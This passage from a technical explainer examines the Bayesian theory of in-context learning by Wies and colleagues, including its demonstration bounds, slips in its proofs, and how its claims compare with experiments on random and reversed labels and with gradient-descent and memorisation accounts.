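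The bound is so high because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of possible values. The token floor allows a single demonstration to favour either task by up to 1,382 nats, and the calculation allows for such extremes being common. If each demonstration's advantage for the true task always lay between −100 and 500 nats, the same inequality would require 54 demonstrations. The proof is also looser than necessary. Wies and colleagues use a factor of 16 where the standard form of the inequality allows 8, and using 8 would halve both totals.

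The squared length in the formula is also less of a problem than it looks, because longer demonstrations usually contain more evidence. If the KL divergence grows in proportion to T, the two effects cancel.

### "Efficient" learning and three slips in print

Wies and colleagues call a class of tasks efficiently learnable if the required numbers grow only polynomially in certain quantities. "Efficiently" here describes growth, so a polynomial bound can still allow a requirement of 9,300 demonstrations, but it does rule out, for example, a requirement that grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

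The published definition requires polynomial growth in log(1/ε), log(1/δ) and the logarithm of the number of tasks. With the union bound included, the bound on demonstrations meets this requirement if no task's prior is far below what it would be if all tasks were equally likely. The bound on pretraining doesn't, because the first assumption guarantees only polynomial growth in 1/ε and 1/δ. Going from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.001 multiplies 1/ε by 100 but log(1/ε) only by 3. In their March 2023 preprint, Wies and colleagues defined efficiency in terms of 1/ε and 1/δ, and the assumption is strong enough for that definition.

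Theorem 2 also omits a factor of 8. As printed, it requires a KL divergence above log(1/(c₁c₂)), but it relies on Lemma 1, which requires eight times that. In the worked case, the two thresholds are 13.8 and 110.5 nats, so two tasks 50 nats apart would meet the theorem's printed condition but not the lemma's.

The remaining slip is a wrong sign in the appendix proof of Theorem 1. The proof bounds the true task's contribution to the margin by c₁²P(y|x) − P(ỹ|x)/c₁², and a sign error in the next line makes this look larger than it is. A tighter calculation fixes the problem. The rival label's term picks up a factor of 1/c₁ in the numerator, and dividing by the denominator's bound multiplies it by c₁, so the two cancel:

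$$c_1^2P(y\mid x) - P(\tilde y\mid x) = \Delta - (1-c_1^2)P(y\mid x) \ge \Delta - (1-c_1^2)$$

This is the inequality the proof needs. The division is valid when the numerator is positive, which Theorem 2's margin requirement guarantees once there are enough demonstrations. The problem does not arise when c₁ = 1, so the worked case is unaffected.

### How the result compares with other proofs

Xie and colleagues proved an earlier theorem for a narrower setting. In their model, each latent task is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a token from each one. The task sets the probabilities of the moves. They assume that the language model has learned the pretraining distribution perfectly, and their guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many demonstrations. Wies and colleagues allow any mixture of tasks that satisfies their assumptions,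 tolerate imperfect pretraining, and show that a finite number of demonstrations is enough.

Both proofs require well-separated tasks. Xie and colleagues also have results for tasks too similar to meet this condition, but Wies and colleagues offer no guarantee for them. Tasks that are hard to tell apart generate similar text, so confusing them adds little error. Under additional assumptions, the remaining excess error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the length of a demonstration.

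Experiments by Xie and colleagues raise a doubt about the accurate-pretraining assumption. They trained small networks on about 10 million tokens from a mixture of five artificial tasks. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 demonstrations, a 12-layer transformer reached 81.2% accuracy, and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes tokens one by one, reached 95.8%. Yet the transformer was slightly better at predicting held-out text from the pretraining distribution, with a loss of 1.33 against 1.35. A model's average loss on such text evidently doesn't determine how well it handles prompts, so the assumption has to cover every possible string, and a low pretraining loss can't confirm it.

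Reordering the same four demonstrations also changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points in these experiments. The bound in Lemma 1 is the same for every order, and Wies and colleagues list sensitivity to order as an open question. When prompted with tasks outside the mixture, the network failed to learn them, as Bayes' rule predicts for a task with a prior of zero.

Later work replaces some of the assumptions. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, prove a bound on pretraining error for a simplified transformer that gives every demonstration equal weight. They can do this because their pretraining and test prompts are alike, all numerical regression problems, so they don't have to explain why a model works on prompts unlike its training text.

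Wakayama and Suzuki also find exponentially fast convergence in identifying the type of task, at a rate that depends on how much the evidence typically varies rather than on its most extreme possible values. Suppose the advantage per demonstration averages 200 nats, as in the worked case, and varies around that average in a roughly bell-shaped curve with a spread of about 100 nats. With 10,000 task types, the part of their error bound that covers misleading samples then falls below 0.05 after 25 demonstrations. The settings differ too much to apply this number to text, but it suggests that much of the 9,300 may come from guarding against extremes.

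The minimum prior and the required separation are harder to defend if tasks vary continuously, like the slope of a line. There are then infinitely many tasks, so they can't all have a prior above c₃, and some are arbitrarily close to the true one. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2025) bounds the average difference between the true task and the tasks favoured by the prompt. The main term of the bound is proportional to log(1/π)/k, where π is the prior density at the true task and k now counts all the data points in the prompt. Making a task a hundred times rarer adds only 4.6 to the logarithm. But the error bound falls in proportion to 1/k instead of exponentially, and the proof assumes the model makes the best possible Bayesian predictions.

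## Whether prompts only identify tasks or also teach them

Wies and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning one, but they assume much of this from the start.

### How the assumptions exclude task learning

Near-independence means that, within any one task, the demonstrations hardly affect the label of the next input. Adding a prompt multiplies a label's probability under that task by a factor between c₁² and 1/c₁². With c₁ = 0.95, each of two equally likely labels keeps a probability between 0.45 and 0.55. Even at about 0.87, the lowest c₁ that the margin condition allows, the range is only 0.38 to 0.62. The prompt can therefore do little except change how much weight each task gets. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (ICML 2024), which Levine also co-wrote, likewise treats a language model as a mixture that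 prompts reweight.

This is a strong assumption about ordinary text. It applies to any two strings, so with c₁ at 0.87, one paragraph can make the next at most 15% more probable than it would have been on its own. But when a news story names a senator in its first paragraph, the name becomes far more than 15% more likely to appear in the second. Wies and colleagues argue that consecutive paragraphs are not highly dependent within a single task. One could make that true of the news story by treating stories about each senator as a separate task. This would require few extra demonstrations, because the bound depends on the prior only through its logarithm. However, the pretraining data would not include a task for a senator elected later.

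Rules raise the same difficulty. Some web pages, such as puzzles and worksheets, set out a new rule in their first lines and apply it in later ones. Training on such pages could teach a model to pick up rules from its input. Under the theory's near-independence assumption, these pages can't count as a single task, because their later lines depend on their earlier ones. The theory can include them only by counting each rule as a separate task, which gives any rule absent from pretraining a prior of zero.

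The accurate-pretraining assumption is hard to check because a low average loss doesn't guarantee accuracy on prompts, as Xie and colleagues' results with small networks showed. If strings resembling a prompt make up a billionth of the pretraining text and the model's loss on them is 10 nats too high, its average loss rises by only 0.00000001 nats.

Wies and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They note that real pretraining data are noisy, so assuming the data perfectly match a mixture of tasks is an idealisation. They also leave open the effect of demonstration order, how their results extend to new tasks, and how model size affects the efficiency of in-context learning.

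### Tasks that differ only in their labels

Suppose two tasks contain the same film reviews, but one labels favourable reviews "Positive" and the other labels them "Negative". The inputs contribute nothing to the KL divergence, which leaves only the labels:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y P_{\varphi^*}(y\mid x)\log\frac{P_{\varphi^*}(y\mid x)}{P_\varphi(y\mid x)} < \log\frac{1}{c_2}$$

The inequality holds because every token's probability is above c₂ and at most 1. Lemma 1 requires a KL divergence above 8·log(1/(c₁c₂)), which is at least eight times this limit. With c₂ = 10⁻⁶, the labels can contribute at most 13.8 of the 110.5 nats required. If each task's preferred label appears 90% of the time, they contribute only 1.76 nats. Such a pair also fails the weaker condition printed in Theorem 2, and one such pair in the mixture makes the theorem inapplicable.

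In a footnote, Wies and colleagues predict sensitivity to labels in such cases. The prediction correctly applies Bayes' rule, since four typical demonstrations, at 1.76 nats each, make up for a prior a thousand times smaller than the rival's. But it doesn't follow from their theorem.

The theory is hard to test by changing labels because it can explain either result. If wrong labels don't hurt performance, the tasks may have been far apart, and if they do, the tasks may have been close together. Ruling out either explanation would require knowing which tasks are in the pretraining mixture and how far apart they are, and web text isn't labeled by task.

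### Experiments with random and reversed labels

Wies and colleagues cite *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) as support. Min and colleagues tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 datasets. They put 16 demonstrations in each prompt and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Scores fell by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences usually lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points. This agrees with the proof, in which most of the evidence about the task comes from the inputs.

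Random labels are a weak test, however. With two labels, about half of the random ones are correct, so on average they favour neither the ordinary task nor its reversal. A model that ignored labels would keep to the ordinary task, but so would one that weighed them by Bayes' rule and started with a strong prior for that task. Making every label wrong is a better test. When Min and colleagues did this with GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the model kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations on multiple-choice questions, but its classification performance dropped by nearly 10%.

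Reversing the labels in a prompt affects larger models much more. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed all the labels in prompts with 16 demonstrations per class. Measured against the true labels, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it gave the reversed answer more than three-quarters of the time. The accuracy of small models barely changed, and that of the original GPT-3 models fell no further than chance. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but the versions fine-tuned to follow instructions did not fall below chance. The study used only 100 test inputs per dataset. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) reports similar experiments with 1,000 test prompts per dataset, and the larger models were again more affected.

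If the pretraining mixture contained no reversed tasks and met the theorem's conditions, text-davinci-002 should have ignored the reversed labels. It did not, so either its pretraining text contained something close to a reversed task, or it learned the reversal from the prompt.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tried to separate identifying a task from learning it, using 16 classification datasets. They used random labels to measure task recognition, their term for task identification. To measure task learning, they replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, removed any description of the task, and reassigned the numbers to classes for each prompt. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew and prompts got longer. Even a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters beat chance by about 10 points with eight demonstrations.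 With numbers as labels, accuracy rose with model size and the number of demonstrations. Given 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model did as well with numbers as with the ordinary labels.

Still, such a prompt leaves little to learn, because a model that already distinguishes favourable reviews from unfavourable ones only has to learn which kind is labelled 0. Pan and colleagues concede that models may be linking the pattern to something they learned in pretraining, which could count as an advanced form of task recognition. Accuracy also rose more slowly on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

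Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the probabilities that models assign to labels, which can change even when the most likely label stays the same. Random labels reduced the log-probability that the largest LLaMA-2 model gave to the correct label on all nine of their tasks. On film reviews the average reduction was 0.51 nats, equivalent to multiplying the probability by 0.6. The harm from random labels grew with the number of demonstrations, which may be one reason why Min and colleagues saw so little of it with 16.

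Two other results from Kossen and colleagues are hard to reconcile with simple Bayesian identification. When they reversed all the labels, the models learned to predict the reversed labels better than chance, but their confidence levelled off below what they reached with correct ones. Under Bayes' rule, enough consistent evidence should outweigh any nonzero prior, so the gap should close, but it showed no sign of closing by the time the context window was full. They also switched the labels partway through the prompt, so that the models saw equal numbers of correct and reversed demonstrations. The models favoured whichever kind came last, whereas Bayes' rule gives the same answer in either order if the demonstrations are independent.

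### Tasks that were not in the pretraining text

The best evidence for task learning among these experiments is a task that Kossen and colleagues built from private messages between two of them. The model had to identify which of the two wrote each message. The messages were not in any pretraining data, so the model could not have learned during pretraining which style belonged to which label. All the LLaMA-2 models did better than chance, and performance improved with more demonstrations and larger models. Of all the models tested, only one small Falcon model failed.

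The models may well have encountered authorship puzzles in general. But in such a puzzle, the right label for a new message depends on the messages before it, which the near-independence assumption rules out. A Bayesian model could solve the puzzle if it had learned a source with this dependence. So the result counts against Wies and colleagues' mixture more than against Bayesian accounts as a whole.

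*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) reports a much larger experiment on artificial tasks, with mixed results. Four models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, each made 1.89 million test predictions on nine tasks, such as saying whether a binary string has an even number of zeros. The data used as little natural language as possible, and 5% of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a model that had learned the rule could score at most 95%. With the best prompt for each task, the models averaged 94% at finding a fixed pattern in a string, 61% at recognising a reversed string, and 16% at calculating the balance left in a vending machine.

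Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 demonstrations, far more than the handful used in most early experiments. On one maze task, with no description in the prompt, accuracy rose from 9% with two demonstrations to 77% with 100. Part of that rise came from more answers being in a readable format, since de Wynter counted unreadable answers as wrong. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), by Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, had already reported gains from longer prompts on problems with and without natural language, though de Wynter notes that its main results came from a single model.

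If a model keeps improving with more demonstrations, that doesn't prove it is learning a new rule. A few demonstrations would be enough to pick out one of a few very different tasks, but telling similar tasks apart can take dozens.

One of de Wynter's checks suggests that prompts only identify tasks. GPT-4o did at least as well, on average, when every demonstration had a negative label, even though such prompts contain no positive examples. Most of the prompts also described the task, so GPT-4o had other evidence about the rule.

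De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning but not a robust one, mainly because accuracy fell when the test inputs came from a different distribution than the demonstrations. De Wynter's definition of learning requires success under such shifts. The theorem by Wies and colleagues guarantees success only when the demonstrations and test inputs share a distribution, so this finding doesn't contradict it. Conventional methods such as decision trees beat the models' average performance on about half of the tasks, but they had 2,000 training examples. De Wynter left out reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, and expects them to do better but still struggle with shifts and complex tasks.

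### In-context learning as gradient descent

Some researchers argue that a transformer runs a learning algorithm on its demonstrations while it processes the prompt. The usual candidate is gradient descent, the repeated gradient steps that pretraining itself uses. Take the demonstrations 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, with 3 as the new input, and fit a line y = wx, starting from w = 0. One gradient step on half the squared error moves w to η(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂), where η is again the learning rate. The prediction for a new input x is then

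$$\hat y = \eta\left[y_1(x_1x) + y_2(x_2x)\right].$$

With η = 0.2, w is 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, and the prediction for 3 is 6.

The formula has the same form as an attention layer without softmax, with x₁x and x₂x as the comparisons and the labels as the values to be summed, so one such layer can carry out the whole step. The slope w exists only in the computation on this prompt, so a network that worked this way could learn a slope that never appeared in pretraining.

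Wies and colleagues discuss three such papers, led by Akyürek, Dai and von Oswald. They reply that these papers show what a transformer can compute, but not why pretraining on natural text would produce weights that compute it, or how many demonstrations would be enough. In related experiments, researchers trained transformers on inputs that already contained demonstrations, so the results don't explain how models handle prompts unlike their pretraining text.

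The objection is fair, but it applies in part to their own theory. They assume an accurate model without showing that training a transformer on natural text produces one. Their theorem also doesn't cover how the network computes its predictions. A network could reach the Bayesian answer through an algorithm that looks like gradient descent, so both accounts could be true.

### When networks memorise tasks and when they generalise

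Small artificial experiments show how the same training method can produce either task identification or task learning. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch on mixtures of tasks and controlled the number of tasks in each mixture. In one setting, each task was an urn with its own proportions of coloured balls, and the network had to predict the next draw from the previous ones.

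They compare the networks with two ideal Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor assigns probability only to urns from training, while the generalising predictor assigns it to any urn the same process could have produced. Suppose the training urns were 10% red and 50% red, and a new urn yields 18 red balls in 20 draws. The memorising predictor puts almost all its probability on the 50% urn, so it gives the next ball a 0.50 probability of being red. If all proportions were equally likely beforehand, the generalising predictor gives (18 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 0.86.

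The networks behaved like the memorising predictor when trained on few tasks and like the generalising one when trained on many. At intermediate numbers, they generalised first, then shifted to memorising as training continued. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off in which memorising fits the training tasks better but requires a more complex solution. A formula based on this trade-off, with three adjustable parameters, predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training. Wurgaft and colleagues found similar transitions in linear regression and in a classification task.

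In these terms, Wies and colleagues' theorem is about the memorising predictor, since it assumes a finite list of tasks, each with a minimum prior. The generalising predictor also uses Bayes' rule, but its prior includes tasks that never appeared in training. The disagreement over whether prompts teach tasks is therefore largely about what prior a model gets from pretraining.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a possible reason why generalising comes first. It analyses very simple models of linear regression and finds that memorisation consists of learning ever finer statistics of the training tasks. A model that has learned only their average and spread cannot tell a training task from a new one like it, so it treats both the same. The analysis covers only regression with normally distributed inputs, although transformers in the same setting also learned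 the statistics in this order.

The mix of tasks matters as well as their number. Azizian and Hasan find that giving unusual tasks a larger share of pretraining helps a model select the right task later, especially when the test tasks differ from the training ones. But it makes the model generalise worse if training data are limited. They tested this on numerical problems. For language models, Tong (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, proposes that pretraining gives the model the ability to go beyond observed tasks, while demonstrations let it retrieve similar tasks or tasks it can combine into the required one.

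Models trained on real text seem to develop both task recognition and task learning. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context performance. Their adaptive combination of two small models outperformed a single model more than twice as large.

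*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes the two abilities to different attention heads. The heads it links to recognition attend more to the demonstrations' labels and are deeper in the network, while those it links to learning attend more to the new input. The heads linked to learning may not be learning a new rule, though, because a head that extracts the meaning of a new film review would be just as useful for applying a rule from pretraining.
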